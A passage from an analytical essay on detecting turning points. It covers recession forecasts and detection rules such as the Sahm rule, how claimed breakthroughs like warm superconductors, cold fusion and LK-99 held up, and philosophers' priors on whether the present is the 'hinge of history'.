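In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was for 3% growth. In October of the recession year, the consensus forecast was still for growth in 35 of the 153 cases.

Forecasters seldom predicted a recession, but their predictions were informative when they did. Recessions followed the 13 predictions made in April of the year before at about three times the base rate of 12%, though 13 is a small sample. Forecasts of growth were much less informative. Recessions followed 139 (11%) of the 1,274 growth forecasts made in October of the year before, so a consensus forecast of growth justified lowering the estimated chance of a recession only from 12% to 11%.

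This way of counting is harsh on forecasters who see a substantial risk of recession but still expect growth on average. Suppose an economist expects 3% growth in a normal year and −3% in a recession, and thinks a recession has a 40% chance. Her average expectation is 0.6% growth, so if a recession follows, she is counted as having missed it. But most forecasters did not see even a raised risk in April, when their forecasts for recession years were almost the same as for other years. The forecasts began to differ only around the middle of the year.

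Counting each year of a slump as a separate recession favours the forecasters, since the later years should be easier to foresee than the first. Greece's long slump supplies six of the 153 recessions, one for each year from 2008 to 2013. The recessions are also not independent tests, since 40 of them fell in 2009. A column on VoxEU, a website for economic research, reports that a more precise definition of recession, using quarterly figures, gives the same result.

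The International Monetary Fund did no better, missing 147 of the 153 recessions in its forecasts from April of the year before. BNN Bloomberg (2019) quotes the economist Andrew Brigden complaining that the fund had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead. He exempted its staff covering Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Nauru from the criticism.

Forecasters may miss recessions because they lack information, or because they fear for their reputations if they predict one that doesn't come. An and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because forecasters also missed booms, which fear for their reputations would not obviously explain. Forecasters were slow to take in news as well. After cutting a forecast by one point between October and April, they cut it by another third of a point on average by the following October. They would not have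 shown this pattern if they had used all the news at once. In recession years, however, the tendency was too weak to establish.

### How long the official dates take

The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* calls the NBER's committee the generally recognised arbiter of recession dates. The committee looks for a decline in economic activity that is deep, widespread and more than a few months long, though an extreme reading on one criterion can make up for a weaker reading on another. The committee has existed since 1978, and the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* lists when it announced each peak, the last month before a recession.

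| Peak | Announcement | Months from peak | Last month of recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 |

The recessions of 1990 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced them, and the recession of 2001 was in its last month. The committee takes even longer to announce that a recession has ended, between 8 and 21 months. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that the committee waits until it has enough data to avoid major revisions, accepting long delays in return for very few false alarms. It could move quickly in 2020 because the downturn was clear, with American unemployment rising from 3.5% in February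 to 14.8% in April.

The recession that began after December 2007 was much harder to recognise. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) draws on a review by the economist James Hamilton to summarise how statistical methods performed at the time. One method used the yield curve, which compares interest rates on short and long loans. Long loans usually have higher rates, and many economists treat an inverted curve, where short rates are above long ones, as a warning of recession. The method's estimate of the chance of recession peaked at 50% in April 2007, nine months before the recession started, and had fallen to 0.1% by 20 August 2008, in the recession's eighth month. Two other methods detected the recession in January 2009, a month after the committee announced it.

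Recessions are hard to recognise early partly because statisticians revise the figures. In January 2002, the published output figures for 2001 gave no clear sign of a recession. By the end of 2002, the revised figures showed output falling in three successive quarters of 2001. Historians who use the revised figures will wonder how anyone could have doubted that there was a recession, even if they have no hindsight bias, because they are looking at evidence that nobody had at the time.

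### Adding up weak evidence

Statisticians have a standard way to decide when several poor quarters amount to a turn. The running score with which Xie and colleagues detected a small shift in random numbers is an example of it, the cumulative-sum rule. To detect a fall in growth, the rule is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + c − x(t)),

where x(t) is growth in quarter t and S is the score, which rises when growth is below the benchmark c and falls when it is above. The alarm threshold is h.

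A sensible value for c is halfway between average growth in good times and average growth in recessions. If those are 0.8% and −0.2% a quarter (invented figures), c is 0.3%. If growth follows a bell curve with the same spread in both, c − x is proportional to the logarithm of how many times more likely growth of x is in a recession than in good times. The score therefore gives each quarter's evidence the right weight.

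Here are four quarters of invented growth figures with c = 0.3 and h = 1.5.

| Quarter | Growth, x | S(t−1) + 0.3 − x | Score, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The alarm comes in the fourth quarter, but with h = 0.5 it would have come in the third. At that lower threshold, though, a single quarter of −0.3% growth in the middle of a boom sets off the alarm, because it raises the score from 0 to 0.6. Growth of 0.9% in the next quarter would return the score to zero, and the alarm would have been false. With h = 1.5, one bad quarter can trigger the alarm by itself only if output falls by more than 1.2%.

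Data revisions can change the result. Suppose statisticians first reported growth of 0.1% and −0.4% for the last two quarters, then years later revised the figures to −0.3% and −0.6%. The rule would have produced scores of 0.3 and 1.0 at the time, and no alarm. Someone who later tested it on the revised figures would credit it with a detection in the fourth quarter that nobody could have made at the time.

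### False alarms since 2022

In 2022 the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates fast to bring down inflation, and many economists forecast a recession for that year or the next. The yield curve inverted in 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years, but no recession followed. In June 2026 the NBER still listed February 2020 as the latest peak. It has never taken more than about a year to announce a peak, so it is very unlikely to add one for those years now.

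The Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm published in 2019, produced another false alarm in 2024. It takes the average unemployment rate over the last three months, subtracts the lowest such average of the past year, and signals a recession if the difference reaches half a percentage point. Apart from the averaging and the one-year limit, this is the cumulative-sum rule applied to monthly changes in unemployment, because that rule's running score, which never drops below zero, equals the rise in unemployment from its lowest point so far.

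Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, found that the Sahm rule would have detected all nine American recessions from 1960 to 2022, on average 2.1 months after they began, with no false alarms. In July 2024 the rule's indicator was above its 0.5 threshold using the rounded unemployment rates that Sahm uses (0.53), but just below it using exact rates (0.49). In August the exact figure rose to 0.54.

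Michaillat and Saez's rule also required job vacancies to fall. Under this rule, a recession was possible once their measure reached 0.3 and certain at 0.8, and by their account it had made no mistakes since 1929. The measure was 0.54 in August 2024, so they put the chance that a recession had begun at (0.54 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3), or 48%. That number only shows how far the measure had moved from one threshold to the other. It isn't a historical frequency, because in their record every reading above 0.3 had accompanied a recession.

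Michaillat has since described 2023–24 as a labour-market slowdown that many rules misclassified as a recession. The rules detected a real slowdown, but no recession came in 2024, even though anyone relying on them might have cut jobs or investment to prepare for one.

### Why perfect records fail

The Sahm rule's threshold of half a point is the lowest that produced no false alarms in the past. It could hardly be lower, since the measure touched 0.5 in June 2003 with no recession. Choosing a threshold this way guarantees no false alarms in the data used to choose it, so their absence is little evidence of how the rule will perform in future. Since Sahm published the rule, it has faced one recession, which nobody could have missed, and one slowdown, which it wrongly signalled as a recession.

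The general problem is that many rules fit the past. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) counts 137,457 rules that classify the American record from 1947 to 2021, which contains only twelve recessions, without error. Rules that agree on all twelve may still disagree about the next one.

Michaillat tried to choose among such rules more fairly. In the latest version of his paper, from October 2026, he built 95,832 measures from unemployment and vacancies and found that 1,028 of them could separate every recession since 1929 from every other period. He then had a program repeatedly choose a rule using only data up to some past date, and tested each choice on what happened next.

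Tested in this way, the program gave an early warning before the committee's announcement in all six recessions since 1978, by 5.2 months on average. It signalled a recession with certainty 4.8 months after the start on average, compared with 6.3 months for the committee. (Michaillat counts from the first month of the recession, one month after the peak.) The program's only false alarm was in the slowdown of 2023–24. Six correct warnings out of seven is a much better record than that of economists forecasting a year ahead, but the program was detecting recessions that had already begun. It also benefited from hindsight, since Michaillat had seen the whole history before he designed it, as he acknowledges.

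Rules that had given the earliest first warnings in the past did worst when the program tried them on new data. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) includes an extreme example of a rule that warns too early to be useful. It signalled recessions an average of 208.5 months (more than seventeen years) early, with a spread of 158 months.

### The position at the end of 2026

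In October 2025, economists surveyed for Bankrate's *The U.S. economy is slowing* (2025) gave the United States a 39% chance of entering a recession by September 2026. Nine recessions in 63 years make the base rate about 14% a year. Michaillat's current rule gave a 0% probability of recession for August 2026, and no recession was apparent by November, although the committee can take a year to announce one.

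If no recession began, the usual penalty for a forecast, the square of its error, is 0.15 for the economists' 39% and 0.02 for a forecast equal to the base rate. But as with Fermi's 10%, one outcome can't show that 39% was wrong.

Chinn's *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (2026) reported on 17 November that professional forecasters expected growth to continue, with little chance of a fall in output. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026) reported that a betting market put the chance of a recession that year close to zero. Less than eight weeks of the year remained, so those odds are almost no help in predicting 2027. The forecasters' confidence is not very reassuring either, if their forecasts are only as reliable as the consensus forecasts that An and colleagues studied in 63 countries.

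The day after Chinn's post, *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026) reported a warning from the consultancy Oxford Economics that the booming economy looked increasingly late in its cycle. The warning did not include a date for a recession, so nobody can score it.

### How people react to signs of change

A statistical rule keeps the same threshold until somebody changes it, but people who judge by eye may be less consistent. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) tested students' judgement with two imaginary urns, one containing mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. A computer started by drawing from the red urn, and before each draw there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to the blue one. The students knew the mixture in each urn and the chance of a switch. They saw the balls one at a time and judged whether the switch had happened.

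A blue ball is a precise sign of a switch if each urn is 90% one colour, and a noisy sign if each is only 60% one colour. The setting is unstable if the chance of a switch before each draw is 20%, and stable if it is about 2%. Massey and Wu expected students to focus on the balls drawn and pay too little attention to the urns' colour mix and the chance of a switch. Students would then underreact most when the signs were precise and the setting unstable, and overreact most when the signs were noisy and the setting stable.

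In the first experiment, 40 students gave a probability after each ball, and they underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations of odds. In the most precise and unstable combination, a blue ball typically raised their estimate by 12 percentage points instead of 23. In the noisiest and most stable combination, it raised the estimate by 2 points instead of 6. The shortfall in percentage points was larger in the first case, as Massey and Wu expected. But students made half of the correct adjustment in the first case and only two-fifths in the second, so this comparison supports the prediction less than it seems to.

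The second experiment provides better evidence because Massey and Wu chose the sequences of balls so that the correct final answer was close to 40, 50 or 60%, whatever the odds. The 32 students still tended to answer too high when the signs were noisy and the setting stable, and too low when the signs were precise and the setting unstable.

In the third, 50 students earned nine cents each time they correctly predicted the next ball's colour. They should have started predicting blue when the chance of a switch passed 50%. In the noisiest and most stable setting they started, on average, when the chance was only 11%. Two blue balls at the start raise the chance to 11%, but it takes seven in a row to pass 50%. In the most precise and unstable setting they waited until the chance was 90%. That figure overstates their reluctance, because in that setting one blue ball after a run of red ones raises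 the chance from about 22% to 78%, so even a perfect reasoner would never switch at exactly 50%.

Overall, these students changed their predictions 42% more often than a perfect reasoner would have, whereas those in the first experiment had mostly underreacted. Massey and Wu's theory predicts only where people will react more or less strongly. It doesn't predict whether they will overreact in any particular case.

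### Events that happen once

To set c and h, a forecaster needs to know what growth looks like before and after a turn. Economists can learn this from past recessions, but someone watching for a change in technology that has never happened before has data only from ordinary years. She can apply the rule to those years and count the false alarms. If it gives three in sixty years, she can expect one about every twenty years. But she can't measure how often the rule would miss the real change, or how late it would detect it, because both depend on the size of a change she hasn't seen.

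The problem of perfect records is also worse for one-off events such as the atomic bomb. If 137,457 rules fit twelve recessions, far more would fit a single event, and almost anything that happened in 1938 could be mistaken for a sign that the bomb was coming.

Massey and Wu give two business examples but caution against reading too much into them. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving towards manufacturing with X-rays, and committed significant resources to a shift that never happened. In the late 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, and so lost its lead in the American market. Neither company knew how often its industry changed or how reliable the signs were, whereas the students could see both probabilities on the screen.

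If great changes in technology are rare and most signs of them are noisy, the experiments suggest that people will react too strongly to a typical sign. When a sign of a rare change is precise, as the first chemical evidence of fission was, the two kinds of neglect would have opposite effects. Neglecting the rarity of the change would make people react too strongly, while neglecting the precision of the sign would make them react too weakly.

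Practice may not correct these errors. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) found that people improved with experience on average, but in some settings they hardly learned at all. How much they learned depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was. Economists usually find out within a couple of years whether a recession they predicted came, but someone who predicts that a technology will transform the world may wait decades, with no committee to date the turning point.

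## Announced breakthroughs and how many held up

Announced breakthroughs often take much longer to judge than recession forecasts, because a finding can be correct and still lead to nothing useful. Medicine has some of the best records of how breakthroughs turned out, since new drugs have to go through published trials and then a regulator.

### One in 101

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) followed up 101 articles from six major science journals, published between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a new way of treating or preventing disease. By October 2002, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in at least one randomised trial, and 19 had at least one favourable result. Five of the technologies were licensed, and doctors used only one of those widely.

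Roughly twenty years after the announcements, 5% of the promises had led to a licensed treatment and 1% to one in common use. The 1% is very uncertain, because one success in 101 is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 5%. The other papers weren't necessarily wrong, since a company may drop a sound idea because a rival drug works better or too few patients would buy the treatment.

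### What each percentage counts

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) drew on 122 systematic reviews of how treatments had fared in animals and in people. Of the 281 therapies first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, 50% had reached a human study of some kind, 40% had reached a randomised trial and 5% had been approved.

The 5% approval rate from Ineichen and colleagues includes treatments that failed in animals. *The 5% Problem*, a July 2026 article on how scientists have responded to the figure, wrongly describes it as the rate for treatments that succeed in animals. The rate for those treatments is probably higher. However, scientists may be more likely to review a field once some of its treatments have reached patients, which would make the 5% too high.

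The mix of diseases matters even more. Of the 281 therapies, 166 were for circulatory diseases, including stroke, and only 1% of those won approval, compared with about 10% of the other 115.

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of treatments for injuries in small rodents, reports that 20% of 1,257 animal studies concerned a therapy that went on to human trials. Among 83 drugs with enough trial data to classify, three were new drugs that regulators approved for the use tested. These two rates can't be multiplied to get an overall approval rate, because the first counts studies and the second counts drugs, and a single drug may be the subject of dozens of studies.

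| Source | What counts as one case | Cases | Approved or licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | An article that promised a treatment | 101 | 5% |
| Ineichen and colleagues | A therapy first tried in animals at least ten years before | 281 | 5% |
| *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* | A drug for injuries that had already reached human trials | 83 | 4%, as new drugs for the use tested |

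Few early signs distinguished the promises that came true. A technology moved into human trials about eight times as fast if one of the original article's authors worked in industry. That may only be because companies pick promising findings and can pay for trials, and five licensed treatments are too few to show whether industry involvement predicted success. Being highly cited does not seem to help much. According to *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised trials, which is between the 27% and 40% in the two larger samples.

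The strength of the animal results may not help either. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a survey of 1,026 stroke treatments tried in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had shrunk the damaged area of the animals' brains about as much as those that did not.

### Gartner's hype cycles

Outside medicine, the closest thing to a long, dated list of promising technologies is a chart that the research firm Gartner has published every year since 1995. It places each technology on a curve that climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises gently to widespread use. If the curve is right, technologies normally go through a period of disappointment before they succeed.

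Michael Mullany, a technology investor, checked twenty years of hype cycle charts in December 2016. He had searched for an earlier retrospective and found nothing useful, he writes in the opening reprinted in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The Economist later extended his work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), which estimates that "maybe a fifth" of breakthrough technologies went through the whole cycle. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten did not rise again. Other technologies, such as cloud computing and solar power, spread widely without a bust.

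Both reviews are rough, because Gartner chooses the technologies and uses its judgement to place each one, and because a technology that has not yet recovered may still do so. Some technologies never become ready to score. Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017) quotes Mullany's example of quantum computing, which people in 2000 considered more than a decade away. He thought it probably still was.

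Mullany also complained that some major technologies had never appeared on the charts. He picked the examples himself, so they can't show how common such omissions are.

Academic studies are more careful but cover less. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, looked at 46 energy technologies on the charts for 2003 to 2009, compared three of them with counts of news articles and internet searches, and strongly criticised Gartner's method. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports, but the two studies share an author, so the second is hardly independent. It also isn't clear whether the height of the curve stands for expectations or visibility, as Shi and Herniman (2023) point out in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, so the curve can fit many different histories.

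Physicists can sometimes settle a clear claim in weeks. Three famous announcements show what someone without special knowledge could have worked out at each stage, though they can't provide a base rate.

### Warm superconductors, 1986–1987

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance and expels magnetic fields. From 1973 until 1986, no material was known to do this above about 23 kelvin, or 23 degrees above absolute zero. In September 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's laboratory near Zurich published a paper on a ceramic of barium, lanthanum, copper and oxygen whose resistance began to fall abruptly at around 30 kelvin.

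That was about the limit most physicists then accepted, based on estimates of how strongly a crystal's vibrations can bind electrons into pairs. The limit was a rule of thumb for familiar kinds of material, so an unfamiliar one could exceed it without breaking any law of physics.

A careful outsider should still have been doubtful a week after publication. Physicists had seen so many unrepeatable reports of this kind that they nicknamed them "unidentified superconducting objects". Bednorz and Müller had put the word "possible" in their title, and their paper did not yet show that the ceramic expelled magnetic fields. The public evidence was much the same a month after publication.

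In November a group at the University of Tokyo repeated the result and also found the magnetic effect. It announced this at a meeting in Boston in early December, where Paul Chu's group from the University of Houston also reported a confirmation. The first independent replication therefore came two to three months after publication. By March 1987, six months after publication, there was no longer any reasonable doubt about the result. Laboratories around the world were making the ceramics, and Chu and his colleagues had found one that worked above 90 kelvin.

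### Cold fusion, 1989

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The palladium absorbed deuterium, and they said the cell gave off more heat than chemical reactions could produce.

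Fleischmann and Pons's claim of cold fusion was much harder to reconcile with theory. Deuterium nuclei repel each other, and inside palladium they are further apart than in ordinary deuterium gas, where they practically never fuse. About half of the fusion reactions between them release a neutron. Fusion producing one watt of heat should therefore release nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stayed beside the cell for an hour. Fleischmann and Pons reported tens of thousands of neutrons a second.

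Fleischmann and Pons suggested that an unknown nuclear process was producing the heat in their cold fusion experiments. An outsider could have learned within the first week that the neutrons expected from fusion were missing, and should have concluded that an error in measuring the heat was far more likely than a new kind of nuclear reaction.

On 10 April, Texas A&M University announced that its chemists had seen excess heat in a cold fusion experiment, and the Georgia Institute of Technology announced that it had detected neutrons. Georgia Tech withdrew its claim within days, after finding that its neutron detector was responding to heat. Texas A&M's result also turned out to be an error. But Stanford had reported excess heat too, so a month after the press conference, someone who only counted announcements might have thought cold fusion was being confirmed.

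On 1 May a team from the California Institute of Technology told a meeting of physicists in Baltimore that it had looked carefully for heat, neutrons and other products of fusion and found none. Britain's Harwell laboratory gave up its extensive search in June. By September an outsider could safely have dismissed the original claim, and in November a panel advising the US Department of Energy said the evidence was not persuasive.

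### LK-99, 2023

On 22 July 2023 researchers in Seoul posted two papers online claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. They also released a video of a dark flake tilting above a magnet, with one edge still touching it.

No known law forbids a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure. But the record at ordinary pressure was about 135 kelvin, less than half of room temperature (about 295 kelvin), and the mineral that LK-99 came from is an insulator. A week after the announcement, outsiders had only the papers and a video of a tilting flake, and ordinary magnetism can also make a flake tilt. Given the earlier false reports, doubt was the right response.

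The recipe needed only common ingredients and a few days in a furnace, so many people tried it. By 31 July, groups in India and China had reported samples that did not superconduct. The next day a Chinese team posted a video of another partly floating speck, which many people online took as confirmation.

Within a month, other researchers had explained both main signs. Some samples were weakly ferromagnetic, which accounted for the tilting. The recipe also left behind copper sulphide, which changes its structure at about 104°C, almost exactly the temperature at which the Seoul group had seen the resistance drop. Pure crystals of LK-99 were insulators. An outsider could have stopped following the story in late August and would have had no good reason to resume in the following months.

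### Does quick replication mark a real breakthrough?

A popular rule says that a breakthrough is real if other laboratories quickly repeat it. Taken literally, the rule fails these three cases.

| Announcement | First apparent confirmation | First strong evidence against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm superconductors, September 1986 | 2–3 months | None | Real |
| Cold fusion, March 1989 | 18 days | 39 days | Not real |
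| LK-99, July 2023 | 10 days | 9 days | Not real |

The real discovery took longest to confirm, partly because few people noticed the paper at first. The false ones attracted many researchers immediately, and the more people test a claim, the more likely it is that one of them will confirm it by mistake. Suppose 100 laboratories test a false claim, and each has a 5% chance of an error that looks like success (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one apparent confirmation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. An outsider can therefore learn almost nothing from the first confirmation of a famous claim.

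The share of attempts that succeed is much more informative. If the effect were real and half of the laboratories could reproduce it, about 50 would succeed instead of five. But this share is hard to observe in the first weeks, because a laboratory that sees the effect calls the press, while one that sees nothing suspects its own equipment and keeps trying.

A long series of confirmations can mislead. In 1994 a study of a few hundred people, which appeared on the cover of *Nature*, seemed to show that variants of a single gene explained 75% of the genetic differences in bone density. Ioannidis recounts that more than 100 studies followed, most of them small. One analysis of the combined results put the probability of getting them by chance at less than one in a million billion. Then a study about 100 times larger than the original found no effect, and the gene explained less than 1% of the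 differences.

A calculation by Ioannidis helps to explain this. Suppose the odds that a treatment works are one to ten before testing, and a small trial has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. After one positive trial, the chance that the treatment works is about 29%. A second positive trial raises it to about 62% if the two trials' errors are independent, but adds little or nothing if both trials share the same flaw.

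A better rule would require different kinds of evidence from the same samples. The Tokyo group saw both the loss of resistance and the expulsion of magnetic fields, and few errors would produce both. In January 1939, physicists in several countries likewise used more than one method to confirm fission within weeks. A result is also more likely to hold up if other people can improve on it. Within months of the Zurich paper, laboratories had changed the ceramic's ingredients and raised its working temperature, whereas the excess heat from cold fusion cells remained erratic.

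### Where the rule cannot help

Outsiders cannot replicate a secret project's results. No independent laboratory confirmed the atomic bomb before Hiroshima, so an outsider who waited for confirmation would not have recognised the breakthrough until the war was nearly over. The Wrights had a milder version of this problem, since no one else had a machine that could match theirs in 1905.

Some experiments are too expensive to repeat. When the American LIGO observatory announced in February 2016 that it had detected gravitational waves, no other working instrument was sensitive enough to check. A European detector first joined in a detection in August 2017. An outsider could still reasonably believe the first announcement, because LIGO had two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, and both had recorded the same signal within a hundredth of a second of each other. The matching signals were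 weaker evidence than a replication by a rival team, but they ruled out most local faults.

In medicine, the decisive result takes years. Ineichen and colleagues found that therapies that reached a randomised trial did so a median of seven years after the first animal study, and those that won approval did so after a median of ten. A laboratory can repeat a mouse experiment within months, but this does not show that the treatment will help patients.

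Replication also can't show how much a real discovery will matter. In 1987 many people expected the new ceramic superconductors to bring levitating trains and power lines that waste no electricity. But the ceramics are brittle and hard to make into wire, and nearly forty years later engineers use them in some powerful magnets and a few short stretches of cable. Most hospital MRI scanners still rely on a metal superconductor known since the 1960s.

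## How likely is it that the present is a turning point?

Economists have dozens of past recessions to learn from, but there is only one human history, so there are very few past cases against which to judge the claim that all of it depends on the present. Any estimate of how likely that claim is therefore depends heavily on the prior. Philosophers have proposed priors that differ by a factor of more than a billion, partly because they are answering different questions.

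The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and later called the present "the hinge of history". He gave very little argument for this. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) makes the claim more precise and concludes that it is probably false. Parfit's claim is much stronger than the claim that the present is a turning point, since history can have many turning points but only one most important period.

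### MacAskill's low prior

MacAskill defines the "influentialness" of a time as "how much expected good one can do" by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. Expected good is the total value of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Influentialness also depends on what people know, so a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential in this sense.

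He chose the definition to help people who want to do good decide whether to give now or later. Money invested at 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so giving it away now makes sense only if today's opportunities are unusually good.

He tests the claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. For his prior, he treats each of us as a random draw from all those people. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If it is a trillion trillion, the chance is 1 in a million trillion.

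Raising the claim's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires evidence that is about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill estimates that a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance provides a factor of about 3, so reaching ten million would take fifteen such trials, all independent and in agreement. The case for the claim consists of informal arguments about extinction and artificial intelligence, and he doubts they are anywhere near that strong.

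MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy". If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. In the same way, a person who concludes that he lives at the most influential moment ever should suspect his reasoning first. As an example of people overrating the importance of their own time, MacAskill cites Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin in the third century BC, who urged him to conquer his rivals because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." The example is odd because Li Si, though he exaggerated, had noticed a real turning point. The king went on to unify China for the first time, and although his dynasty soon fell, later ones kept reuniting the country.

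### Laplace's rule

In 2019, Toby Ord replied to a draft of MacAskill's argument, saying that the prior should favour early periods for events such as human extinction or one group permanently imposing its values on the world. If such an event happens early, it can't happen later. He objected that MacAskill's prior gave one almost no chance of happening in the next century, before anyone had looked at the evidence.

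Ord's model belongs to the same family as a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating how likely an event is from how often it has happened so far. The rule gives an answer even for an event that has never happened. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period, and that before the first period every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n periods without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is

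1 / (n + 2).

One way to remember this is to add two imaginary periods to the record, one with the event and one without. After 100 centuries without the event, the extended record has one event in 102 centuries, so the chance for the next century is 1 in 102.

Suppose humanity will last 10,000 centuries. A uniform prior gives each century a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. These chances must add up to 1 because one of the centuries must be the most influential, whereas Laplace's rule is about the first event of a kind, which may never happen.

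The gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 102 comes mostly from how much each estimate changes after 100 centuries without the event. Before any centuries have passed, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 101 chance that the first 100 will pass without the event. The chance that the event first happens in century 101 is therefore 1/101 × 1/102, or 1 in 10,302, almost the same as under the uniform prior. But the rule puts nearly all its probability on the first 100 centuries, so once they have passed without the event, the chance for the next century rises to 1 in 102. Under the uniform prior, it rises only to 1 in 9,900.

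MacAskill objects that Ord's approach treats "most influential" differently from other superlatives. Under Laplace's rule, the first person who ever lived would have had an even chance of being the funniest person of all time. This is a good objection to using the rule for superlatives, and Ord agreed that he wouldn't use it for most of them. The objection is weaker against using the rule for extinction, which can happen only once. But people might be unable to prevent a catastrophe in their century, so the probability of extinction doesn't measure their influence.

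### Where to start counting

Laplace's rule needs a starting date, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Start of the count | Centuries without the event | Chance for the next century |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of our species | About 2,000 | 1 in 2,002 |
| Beginning of farming | About 100 | 1 in 102 |
| 1800 | About 2 | 1 in 4 |

Ord preferred to count lives instead of years. He estimated that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century makes up far more than 1 part in 2,000 of human experience. Counting this way, he got a chance of about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with a slightly different version of the rule.

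The length of a period matters less once the record is long. After 100 empty centuries, the rule gives a 0.98% chance for the next century, and counting the same record as 1,000 empty decades gives 0.99%. In a short record, the length matters a great deal. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows this by applying the rule to artificial general intelligence, counting from 1956, when the field began. Taken literally, the rule with one-year periods would then have given researchers a 91% chance of success within ten years. With two-year periods this would have been 83%, and with months 99%. By 2020, after 64 years of failure, the rule with one-year periods gave a 20% chance of success by 2036. Starting the count in 1800 lowers that to 7%, and starting in 2000 raises it to 43%.

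Davidson thinks the rule's main fault is that it assumes a 50% chance of success in the first period, which is too high for any ambitious research project. He instead sets that first chance by looking at comparable projects. If it is 1 in N, then in his main version the chance of success in the next period, after n failures, is 1 / (N + n). His central choice for a year of AI research was 1 in 300, so 64 years of failure lowered the annual chance only to 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance of success by 2036. He also did the calculation with researchers' time and computing power in place of years, and his overall estimate for 2036 was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

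These figures are from 2021, and Davidson deliberately left out any evidence of how well AI was progressing. They show that the answer depends mostly on the first guess, because a record of failure is weak evidence against something nobody expected to happen quickly. Davidson says that guess is highly subjective.

### If humanity might end soon

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity goes on to have an enormous future, so anyone who knew it to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction.

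Mogensen's mathematical point is that a reasoner who is unsure how long humanity will last must average the chances, and cannot simply divide by the average length. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that 10,000 centuries remain, including this one. The average number remaining is about 9,000, which suggests a 1 in 9,000 chance that this one is the most influential of them. The correct figure is

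0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1/10,000 ≈ 10%.

In his own example, if there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last, a person alive then has at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from then on. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

The mathematics is right, but nearly all of the 10% comes from the possibility that this is the last century. In that case it would be the most influential century remaining simply because no others followed, even if nobody alive could do anything about the disaster. Someone who put the chance of extinction this century at 0.1% would get a prior of about 0.1%. So Mogensen has shown that the prior need not be tiny, but its size depends on the risk of extinction, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

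MacAskill's second argument is that influence has been rising and will probably keep rising. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done more good by leaving his money to us. People in 2400 may think the same of us. Mogensen answers that the choice between giving and saving depends on how the two compare at the same date. Europeans in 1600 were probably also bad at investing for the distant future, so the rise in what people can achieve by giving does not show that saving is better now.

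### Growth that cannot last

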